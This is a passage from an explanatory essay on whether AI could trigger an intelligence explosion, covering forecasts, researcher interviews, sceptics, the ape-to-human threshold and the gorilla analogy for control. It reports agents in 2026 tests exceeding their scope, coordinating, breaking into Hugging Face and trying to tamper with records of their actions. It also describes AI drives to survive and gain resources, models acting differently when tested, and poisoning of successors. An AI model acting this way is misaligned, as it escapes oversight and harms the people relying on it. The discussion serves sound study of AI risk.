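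Moving every date on the panel's list earlier would overcorrect for this. The same burst of progress can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once, so a dozen misses are closer to one mistake than to twelve. People also choose benchmarks partly because computers can score them, and AI has improved fastest at that kind of work. A panel's date could therefore be far too late for the Olympiad and roughly right for accountants.

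Forecasters can also expect progress too soon, as the AI Futures Project's record shows. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and then speeds up its own development. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace held, AI would reach the scenario's coding milestone in spring 2028 instead of March 2027.

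The group graded its own predictions, so the result calls for some caution, though it did report a shortfall. The group has also revised its forecasts. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full coding automation about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Four months later, after shortening its estimate of how long time horizons take to double, the group moved its median forecasts earlier. Much of this movement came from rethinking the model. A forecast that shifts by years in both directions within 12 months has a margin of error of at least several years.

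### What AI researchers told interviewers

The reasons behind predicted dates are easier to learn from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

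Most participants accepted the basic idea of recursive self-improvement, and only two clearly rejected the possibility. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research, and eventually does all of it.

The participants disagreed about what would follow. Sixteen doubted explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven raised computing power as a possible limit, and five raised data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of those fifteen thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

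Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had watched one objection after another prove false. Others replied that these companies attract believers and depend on investors, who reward bold claims. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. Both groups could easily be biased in these ways, so neither group's confidence is strong evidence without its arguments.

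The study can't show how common these opinions are. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and the search favoured people who had already written about the subject. Field and colleagues also defined an explosion for participants as exponential growth that becomes self-sustaining. Exponential growth at the present rate would not be an explosion, so some of the doubters may have been rejecting a stronger claim than the one in the definition.

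The answers contain a few testable expectations. One company researcher thought a time horizon of 40 hours would be an important milestone and might take another five doublings. By the following spring, METR had measured at least 16 hours, which left little more than one doubling. Participants also expected later milestones to be harder for outsiders to observe. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

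### The sceptics' arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad makes perhaps the most careful case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and that its supporters have not given enough evidence for it. Growth would have to stay fast over an enormous range of abilities, even as good ideas became harder to find, slow parts of the process held back the rest and physical resources ran short. Any one of these obstacles could stop the process. To show how quickly ideas get harder to find, he cites the finding that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

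That number supports his case less than it seems to. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is continuous growth of about 35 percent a year, while an 18-fold increase in researchers over four decades is only about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return to research in chips of about 5, well above the 1 that a fully automated loop needs for an explosion. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without preventing one.

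This reply doesn't remove the other obstacles Thorstad describes. Chip design also needed factories and capital, which extra researchers can't replace, and past high returns might not last. His argument is strongest against an explosion that continues until machines are vastly more intelligent than people. It is weaker against one that fits five years of progress into six months, because the favourable conditions would have to hold over a much shorter range.

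François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC-AGI benchmark, disputed the idea of a self-improving mind in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that a brain achieves little without the tools, language and knowledge that a civilisation supplies, so redesigning the brain alone would not set off an explosion. In his view, civilisation as a whole is the system that improves itself, and science is its clearest example. Scientists have had exponentially more colleagues, money and computers over time, but he judged that their progress had been only roughly linear.

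His first point works well against Good's lone machine, but less well against millions of AI researchers, which would start with civilisation's written knowledge and a laboratory's tools. The second is harder to answer, because AI shows the same pattern. Each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs. But science has never been able to manufacture scientists, as AI development might. If each advance added enough research effort to produce the next, linear progress would begin to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that AI does not yet add that much.

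The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that existing systems "do not come close" to self-sustaining improvement. He wrote after OpenAI had announced hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, many of which he accepts as correct. Google's AlphaEvolve can improve algorithms, including some used to train its own language model, but people still set the goals. Klainerman asks what mathematical objective could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and he expects major advances in AI to need new ideas of that kind from people.

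Klainerman compares the problem with attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the parts, but reactions that succeed separately can fail when combined. Similarly, AI systems that can each improve one component may not together form a self-sustaining process.

The comparison misses the important difference that AI research already works, with people doing whatever the machines can't, whereas a chemist has to get a cell working before it can sustain itself. Companies can hand over one part of the research to machines at a time and take it back if the result is poor. They can also compress several years of ordinary engineering into one without a machine that invents a new physics. If new concepts turn out to be essential and only people can supply them, people will limit the speed of the loop, as they do in Tadepalli's model when some tasks remain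 unautomated.

Klainerman is right that nobody has demonstrated the complete loop, and he reasonably asks those who predict an explosion to explain how it would keep generating new ideas. Narrower evidence could come before a full demonstration, such as whether AI systems get better at choosing which experiments to run. Many of Field and colleagues' participants expected that ability to come last.

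## Whether the step from apes to humans was a threshold

Besides using growth curves and expert panels, forecasters can study human evolution as a take-off in intelligence that has already happened. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago, and since then only the human line has produced cities and spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, argue that a modest change in brains made this immense practical difference. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, they conclude that AI could cross a similar threshold without seeming close to it beforehand.

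Yudkowsky and Soares start by comparing human and chimpanzee brains, which have the same main parts. Humans have no extra engineering module that would explain why only they have been to the moon. The wiring differs somewhat, and humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in planning. But the main difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger, and it reached that size in many small steps. They reason that if small steps could produce such a large difference in ability once, they can probably do it again in AI. They compare the effect to a nuclear pile going critical.

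Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the threshold is for AI. A model three or four times larger might cross it, or developers might first need a new architecture and a decade of research. The record so far is evidence against size alone being enough. They note that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and that GPT-4, four years later, had perhaps 1.8 trillion, which is enough growth for six triplings. The models gained many abilities along the way, but none of the triplings started an intelligence explosion.

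### A scaled-up primate brain

Measurements support most of the anatomical claim. The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. It has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, although *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists studies with average cortical counts from 10 to 21 billion. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the human neuron count at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans, which gives those apes a little under 30 billion. Chimpanzees probably have about as many, since their brains are no larger than a gorilla's.

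The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues made many of these counts by dissolving brain tissue and counting cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, they report that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and that the balance between its cortex and the rest of the brain is ordinary for a primate. The human brain is remarkable for having more neurons than any other primate brain.

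Outside the primates, brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has 257 billion neurons. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. The rest of the brain has about 6 billion, fewer than half as many as the human cortex alone.

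The size of the prefrontal cortex fits less neatly with the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. If the human neocortex is three times as large as the chimpanzee's, people have about five times as much prefrontal cortex. However, the share is only about 10 percent in small primates, so it may rise with brain size. The figures are also old, dating back to the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann.

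Brains in the human line more than tripled in size in the last few million years, as Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues note in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). Spread evenly over three million years, a tripling comes to only about 0.001 percent per generation. People with brains of roughly modern size have existed for around 300,000 years, and for the first 96 percent of that time everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and industry about 250 years ago.

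This delay is a problem for an argument based on brain size. People 100,000 years ago had brains like ours, but little about their lives suggested that humans would one day land on the moon. Larger brains may have been necessary, but something else had to build up before they made much difference, which fits Chollet's point about tools and inherited knowledge.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also uses the timing as evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. If every gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take even ten times as long, so he doubts that returns diminish that steeply, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". One complication is that selection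 for bigger brains may have strengthened as there was more to learn, which could have kept brains growing even while each improvement became harder to find.

### When copying begins to compound

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others have developed a rival explanation, that people are powerful mainly because they learn from one another and keep what earlier generations discovered. Over time this process, which researchers call cumulative culture, produces tools and techniques that no individual could invent in a lifetime.

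Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues simulated how it might begin, using animals with brains of different sizes. A large brain is a disadvantage in itself, but it can hold more useful knowledge, which helps the animal survive and have offspring. An animal can learn by itself, which fills a fixed share of its brain on average, or copy a parent or another adult, which gives it on average a fraction τ of what that adult knows. The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

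At first, copying doesn't help. Suppose every animal can learn 7 units of knowledge alone, and τ is 0.9. A youngster who copies its parent ends up with 6.3 units on average, which is less than it would learn alone. Copying becomes worthwhile only when some adults know more than a youngster could find out for itself.

It begins to compound when selecting good teachers more than makes up for what pupils lose in copying. A simplified version of the mechanism is

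next generation's knowledge = τ × (1 + s) × this generation's knowledge

where s is how much more the chosen teachers know than the average adult. If s is 15 percent, the threshold is a τ of about 0.87:

| Average share copied (τ) | Change per generation | Knowledge after 50 generations, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −8% | 0.015 |
| 85% | −2.3% | 0.32 |
| 90% | +3.5% | 5.6 |
| 95% | +9.3% | 83 |

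Going from 85 to 90 percent is a small change in a pupil, but it determines whether the group's knowledge fades or grows. In the full simulation, growing knowledge soon fills people's brains, which favours larger brains. These let more knowledge accumulate. More knowledge also supports bigger groups, which contain more people to learn from. This is a tipping point in the sense used earlier.

The simulated threshold depends on how the animals learn at the start. If they all already copied one another, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once τ exceeded about 0.85. If they all started as individual learners, which is more realistic, τ had to be close to 1. Muthukrishna and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose assumptions that disfavor copying, so the second threshold may be exaggerated.

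Besides good copying, three other conditions had to hold. The ancestors had to be fairly good at learning alone, so that there was something worth copying, but not so good that copying had no advantage. The environment had to reward knowledge enough to outweigh the disadvantages of big brains. And the most knowledgeable animals had to have only slightly more offspring than the rest. When they had far more, the population filled up with large-brained animals that learned alone, and it often went extinct.

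The simulation shows that such a process could have produced human brains, but not that it did. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes a rival runaway process, in which people needed ever larger brains to outwit one another. The two processes may have worked together. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, a 2020 modelling study, points out that almost any skill could drive the cultural process, provided the skill is mentally demanding, needs accurate copying and helps its owner to reproduce.

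### What chimpanzees learn from each other

If the cultural explanation is right, chimpanzees should copy too little or too inaccurately for knowledge to build up. Some researchers go further and argue that apes never copy know-how. In their view, each ape reinvents a technique for itself, perhaps after noticing where others were feeding.

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this on 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched one of about 75 wooden balls lying nearby, pulled out a drawer and held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. In three months, no chimpanzee managed it, though they tried often and each group once broke the lid off to get at the peanuts.

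The team then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over 39 two-hour sessions per group, 14 more chimpanzees learned the trick. All had seen it work at least nine times, and the order in which they learned fitted the record of who had watched whom. An analysis based on that record gave a weight of only 0.6 percent to the alternative that they had learned by themselves. But copying was unreliable, and one chimpanzee, Renate, never learned despite watching 406 successful attempts.

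Other results are less favourable to the apes. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a community of wild chimpanzees who had stones and nuts available for more than a year but never learned to crack the nuts, even when researchers left out some that were already open. In a 2023 study, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, four chimpanzees at the Zambian sanctuary failed to learn to make stone tools under six teaching conditions. Four is a very small sample, and making a sharp flake is much harder than posting a ball into a drawer.

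The fact that chimpanzees didn't invent something in three months also doesn't prove that they can't. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* cites an experiment in which some chimpanzees without a demonstrator eventually discovered the whole technique. Still, the Zambian experiment makes it hard to maintain that apes never copy know-how. It suggests that apes and humans differ in degree in their ability to copy, as the threshold account requires. However, nobody has measured a chimpanzee's τ, and none of this evidence shows one generation improving on what the previous one taught it.

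### What this would mean for AI

If culture made the difference, the comparison with AI changes, because language models start with much of human culture already in their training data. Quintin Pope bases an objection on this in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once animals could pass their learning on, progress was bound to speed up enormously. AI developers don't start from such a wasteful process, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

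Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since it has had some of both from the start. They suggest that other missing pieces, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, could have a similar effect. This suggestion fits the cultural account better than it fits their argument from brain size. AI agents can copy a file perfectly, but much of what an agent works out during a task is lost when the task ends. If agents reliably passed on those lessons and built on them, they could develop something like cumulative culture. Pope's objection applies less well to the agents' own discoveries than to what people have already written down.

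### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply to the argument from apes. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how his 2018 essay took up the gradualist side of a debate dating back to Robin Hanson's 2008 arguments. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes Christiano's reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture. Natural selection has no foresight, and an individual gains little by teaching others, even if teaching would eventually make its species dominant. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once conditions changed and selection began to favor these abilities, they improved quickly. But AI developers want useful systems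 from the start, so they should find the simple improvements early and usefulness should rise more steadily.

Suppose usefulness is the product of two skills, and evolution improves the first a hundredfold while leaving the second near zero. Usefulness stays near zero too. When the second skill starts to grow, the hundredfold gain in the first shows up in usefulness almost at once. A developer who measured usefulness from the beginning would have worked on the second skill much sooner, and usefulness would have grown without a jump.

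Even if Christiano is right, an intelligence explosion could still happen. Ngo notes that the continuous take-off Christiano expects would be much faster than any mainstream forecast predicts. Christiano's argument mainly affects how much warning there would be, because it implies that AI systems slightly weaker than the decisive ones would already be changing the world.

### The counter-reply

Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Selection for chipping stones and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also handle nuclear physics. So in some designs, he argues, a small addition turns a narrow mind into a very general one, and developers could come across such a design whatever they are aiming for. He adds that having most of a technology often brings almost none of its impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but have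 come nowhere near reaching the moon.

Ngo breaks the dispute into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which he thinks is about 50 percent likely. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, which he thinks is about 30 percent likely. Christiano's argument holds only if the answer to both is yes, and the probability of that would be 15 percent if the two were independent. Ngo stresses that the questions are hard to make precise, so these percentages are rough expressions of doubt.

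He also considers why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives a 45 percent chance that the main reason is that evolution didn't select for it directly, 40 percent that it is of little use without other abilities, and 15 percent that it is too complex to evolve without them. Only the first explanation supports Christiano's view. If either of the others is right, an important skill could appear or become useful suddenly once the supporting abilities were in place, and an AI developer could see the same kind of jump.

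Ngo's case against developers is partly historical. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book, *Perceptrons*, criticized them. Such a delay matters more when computing power is growing quickly. If the supply of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, an idea that arrives five years late will have almost 400 times as much computing power available, and its first results could be correspondingly dramatic. This assumes that the idea works better with more computing power. Ngo thinks this has become more likely but is unsure.

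He also points out that developers aim at usefulness only indirectly. They choose tasks and feedback, and an automatic training process adjusts the network to do well on those tasks. If they choose only tasks that are easy to score, training might neglect an important skill for much the same reason that evolution did.

A commenter on Ngo's post, under the heading *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, thinks the first of his questions is easy, since humans evolved and so there must have been simple changes. The commenter is more concerned with whether people would overlook the equivalent changes in AI. That seems to be the right question to argue about, and it favors Christiano for a reason that can't be found in the evolutionary record. Developers know what people can do, so they can see that their systems lack long-term memory and try to add it. They may fail for years,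 but if many companies are trying to close a known gap, their success is less likely to be a complete surprise.

People can also cover for skills an AI system lacks, as Ngo acknowledges. An animal has to do everything for itself, while an AI system that can do half a job is useful if someone does the other half. AI's economic usefulness should therefore rise more smoothly than the usefulness of intelligence did in evolution. This is less reassuring for AI research, because in Tadepalli's model the tasks left to people hold back the whole process. Closing the last few gaps in AI's skills could then speed up research a great deal, even if each gap was small and well known.

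### What an observer could have measured

Two million years ago, the largest-brained of our ancestors had brains roughly half the size of ours, and elephants had bigger ones. If a scientist had studied our ancestors then with modern instruments, correcting for body size would have helped a little. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that modern humans have brains seven times as large as expected for a mammal of their size, but the same measure ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order. Neuron counts would have been a better guide. They would have put our ancestors ahead of other primates but on the same scaling line, so they would not have shown at what point a few billion more neurons would matter.

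On the cultural account, a more useful measurement is how much of a skill survives from one generation to the next and how often a generation adds to it. This corresponds to the multiplication factor in Fermi's pile. But our scientist would have had to know that it mattered, and the rate of change was tiny. The basic stone hand axe, which appeared soon afterwards, remained in use for more than a million years. If useful knowledge doubled every million years, it grew by less than 0.002 percent per generation, which is too little to detect by comparing parents with children.

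The threshold's position would also have been uncertain. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, it ranged from about 0.85 to nearly 1, depending on how common copying already was. A scientist who measured τ accurately at 0.9 could have predicted either outcome. Even one who correctly predicted a take-off would have known little about when it would happen, as farming was still almost two million years away.

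People watching AI are in a better position because they can run the same agents many times, with and without the notes that earlier agents left, and measure whether each generation does better than the last. If the benefit of the notes fades after a few rounds, knowledge isn't yet compounding. A benefit that kept growing would be a warning, and it could appear long before the agents had done anything spectacular.

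### How much one case can support

The human case shows that a take-off in ability is possible and that it can follow from modest changes to a brain. It can't show how likely a take-off is, because only a species that has been through one can ask the question. Whether one in two lineages with ape-like brains eventually takes off or only one in a million, anyone who wonders about the odds will belong to a lineage that did.

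Elephants, whales and the other great apes have had large brains for millions of years, and none has developed anything like human technology. This suggests that evolution rarely meets all the conditions at once, as the simulation also implies. It is much weaker evidence about AI development, because developers can combine abilities deliberately, without waiting for each one to provide a reproductive advantage. To turn the comparison into a probability for AI, a forecaster would at least need to know which of those species came close and what each lacked.

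## What the comparison with gorillas and ants implies for control

Gorillas also appear in a second argument, about control, which does not depend on how humans became so capable. Gorillas now survive only where people let them, and people might one day depend on AI in the same way. Other writers compare people with ants to illustrate the harm that a powerful party can do without meaning to. The comparison with gorillas is instead about who holds power, though the two often appear together as if they made the same point.

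### Dependence and indifference

The best-known version of the gorilla comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom attributes human dominance to the brain, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. He reasons that the fate of people would depend on any machines that surpassed human intelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and in *Human Compatible* he asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

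Dependence on another species doesn't have to lead to extinction. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, but conservation has since brought their numbers up to around 1,000, according to Information Matters. They recovered because people changed their behaviour, not because the gorillas became cleverer or stronger.

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces a 2015 question-and-answer session in which the physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make a different point. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without having anything against ants, and a very capable AI whose goals conflicted with people's needs could likewise harm them as a side effect. Hawking also gave a reason to expect such conflicts, which he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives and has more resources.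 A very intelligent AI would therefore probably try to survive and gain resources, and people might lose resources they need.

An AI that cared about people would put them in the gorillas' position but not in the ants'. People's treatment of animals gives little support to the suggestion in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) that indifference would grow with the gap in intelligence. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) notes that people keep animals as companions, experiment on them and eat them. The size of the gap alone doesn't determine how the stronger party behaves. A family may love its dog and eat pork, although dogs and pigs are both far less intelligent than people.

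### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people hope that advanced AI would trade with humanity instead of harming it. Others often reply that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this reply is mistaken about ants.

Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks or chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 for sugar. Luring the ants away from foraging might raise the price to $5. She calculates that a colony of meat ants strips about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, more than the weight of crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could therefore clean that floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. Although people can kill ants,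 they can't force them to clean, so they would have to pay them for the work.

In Grace's view, the deal fails because people can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain. If the two could communicate at all, even a simple agreement would help both, such as honey in the garden in return for leaving the house. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply.

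Grace concedes that people would be worse off than ants in another respect, because ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people do. But she thinks AI could become very powerful well before then, and that people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

Her argument shows that weakness alone doesn't rule out trade. Whether trade would protect people depends on prices. Suppose a person needs $20 a day for food, housing and energy, and an AI system can do the same work for $2. An indifferent AI would gain nothing by paying the person a living wage. Trade also protects only what the stronger party can't simply take, and people regularly take land from ants. Even Grace's simplest bargain, in which the ants leave and people spare them, gives the ants no say in where they live. They would escape Hawking's flood, but their future would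 still depend on people, as the gorillas' does.

### The gorilla argument in steps

Written out, the argument from gorillas has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People control what happens to gorillas because people are more intelligent.
2. AI systems could become more intelligent than people by a similar margin.
3. A party with such an advantage gains control over the other, however the advantage arose.
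4. So what happens to people would come to depend on what those AI systems do.

Premise 1 overstates the role of intelligence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a single person with no help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People control gorillas because people cooperate in large numbers and use tools and knowledge from earlier generations. Even so, their control over other species is incomplete. Rats, for example, are hard to get rid of.

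AI systems, however, would have both numbers and inherited knowledge. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run at least millions of AI researchers. They base this on OpenAI, which has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

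A better reason to doubt the comparison is that AI systems run on chips that people own, supply with power and can switch off, whereas early humans never relied on gorillas for anything. But an AI system might get what it lacks from people. Russell explained to a US Senate forum, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), that a system needs no body to have large effects, since it can send email, buy goods and services online, and hire people for any task. Some of the people it threatened could also help it, because a company that profits from its AI agents, or a government that relies on them, has a reason to keep them running.

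People have leverage over AI for now because it depends on them to run power stations and build chips. That leverage would shrink if machines took over this work.

### How large the gap would have to be

Nobody has a scale that could show whether AI will be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of gorillas. Hawking thought an intelligence explosion might open a gap wider than the one between people and snails. Yet people have only about three times as many neurons as gorillas, which suggests that a modest physical difference can be enough to create a large gap in intelligence.

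People also have an advantage over gorillas because they can understand the problem. They can discuss what a more intelligent system might do, test the system and pass laws before it arrives, while gorillas can't do anything comparable about a logging company.

Understanding the situation doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though. Russell compares the danger with losing at chess to a more competent program. A chess player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 percent, even though both know all the rules. That gap is far smaller than the gap between people and gorillas, so premise 2 is stronger than the argument requires.

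But chess players start with equal pieces, and a weaker player can beat a stronger one who starts without a queen. People would start with nearly all the world's land, money and machinery. An AI would therefore need a large enough advantage in ability to overcome that head start, and how large depends on how much people have already handed over to AI.

It also matters how broadly AI surpasses humans. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in areas such as mathematics or cybersecurity long before it does in general, which would give society more time to respond. An advantage in cybersecurity alone could still be dangerous, because so much else depends on computers.

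### What difference it makes to be the maker

Gorillas did nothing to shape humans, an important difference that premise 3 leaves out. With AI, "we get to make the first move", as Bostrom puts it, because people choose what the systems learn from, which behaviour to reward and what the systems may do.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who argues that people will make AI to serve them, just as they bred dogs to serve them. The survey replies that dogs and humans raised in a domestic environment can still be dangerous. A more basic problem with the comparison is that breeders have always been more intelligent than their dogs and have had thousands of years to correct mistakes. They also didn't have to worry that a dog would recognise a safety test and behave differently in it, as some AI models do.

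Developers can also inspect the AI systems they build, but this helps only if they understand what they see. In 2023, Russell called modern AI systems black boxes because people can examine their internals but largely can't understand them. He added that developers train language models to imitate people and can't determine which objectives the models acquire in the process. Researchers have since made progress with tools such as the J-lens, which can detect a model's awareness that it is being tested even when its output doesn't mention it. Such tools are still far from giving a full account of a model's objectives, but they reveal more than gorillas knew about human plans.

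Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers can lose control of AI systems well below superhuman ability. In July, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents went outside their permitted scope, coordinated with each other, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have reported other cases of agents exceeding their scope in tests. People detected the July attack and stopped the agents, so a failure of control at this level of ability was recoverable. But OpenAI's August technical report indicates that the company traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

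An intelligence explosion would also weaken the advantage people have from building AI systems. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI systems take over research, people will have fewer opportunities to find faults and will gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A system with harmful goals might also "poison" its successors by interfering with their development. People would have built the first system, but they would contribute less to each new one. After enough generations, their relation to the newest system could start to resemble the gorillas' relation to humans. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible when people have stopped doing the research themselves.

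### The infant and its mother

Weaker parties sometimes direct stronger ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, often cites a baby and its mother, which he considers the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Fortune, 2025).

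A baby's cry influences its mother only because she cares about the baby, and the same cry might have no effect on an indifferent adult. The baby didn't create that concern and couldn't restore it if it disappeared. Hinton's example shows that the weaker party can do well despite a large gap in intelligence, but developers would still have to work out how to make an AI care about people.

They would also have to direct the motive at the right thing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick triggers the warbler's instinct to feed its young. An AI whose instinct to care was badly aimed might similarly promote something that only resembles human welfare. Even a good mother overrules her baby when she thinks it best, so people in the baby's position might be safe without being in control.

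The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie objects that Hinton's metaphor of AI as a mother is sexist because it treats care as feminine. It also quotes his explanation that people can fire an assistant but can't fire their mother. Being unable to dismiss an AI is a more serious problem for control, because people then have to be right about its motives from the start.

Under Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible*, people could still dismiss a machine. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to learn it from their behaviour. According to the Cato Institute's review, he thinks such a machine would have a positive incentive to let people switch it off, because if they try to, it has probably misunderstood them. This too depends on the machine's motives, since a machine certain of its goal would have no such reason to defer.

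Outside the family, weaker parties often rely on institutions. A patient knows far less than a surgeon, but courts, licensing boards and rival surgeons give the surgeon reasons to be careful. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends similar checks and balances for AI, with four kinds of actor limiting one another's power, instead of trying to confine it. This could work well while the parties are roughly matched, but Chan and colleagues warn that such checks fail once one actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A court can't restrain a party that it can't understand or catch, so the weaker side would then depend on the stronger party's motives, as the baby does.

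### If the gap opens faster than people can respond

*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a flock of sparrows that want to raise an owl. A few birds try to work out how to control an owl while the rest look for an egg, and they constantly fear that the flock will return before they have an answer. Russell makes the same concern more specific, writing that if an intelligence explosion began before people had learned to control machines only slightly more intelligent than themselves, there would be no time left to solve the problem.

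How much time there would be depends on the shape of the acceleration. Chan and colleagues work through a case that begins once AI does all AI research. They use the same equation as the AI version of Jones's model, with A as the quality of AI software. From published estimates for three areas of AI research, they take averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The growth rate then rises by about 31 percent with each doubling of A, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 17 months. Their equation also gives the speed at earlier dates:

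| Months after full automation | Speed of progress, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 times |
| 9.5 | 2 times |
| 12 | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 4.8 times |
| 17 | nearly 10 times |

If a government waited to act until progress had doubled in speed, it would have about seven and a half months before the speed reached ten times its starting value, or four and a half if the figures arrived three months late. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to set up would therefore have to begin before the speed had doubled.

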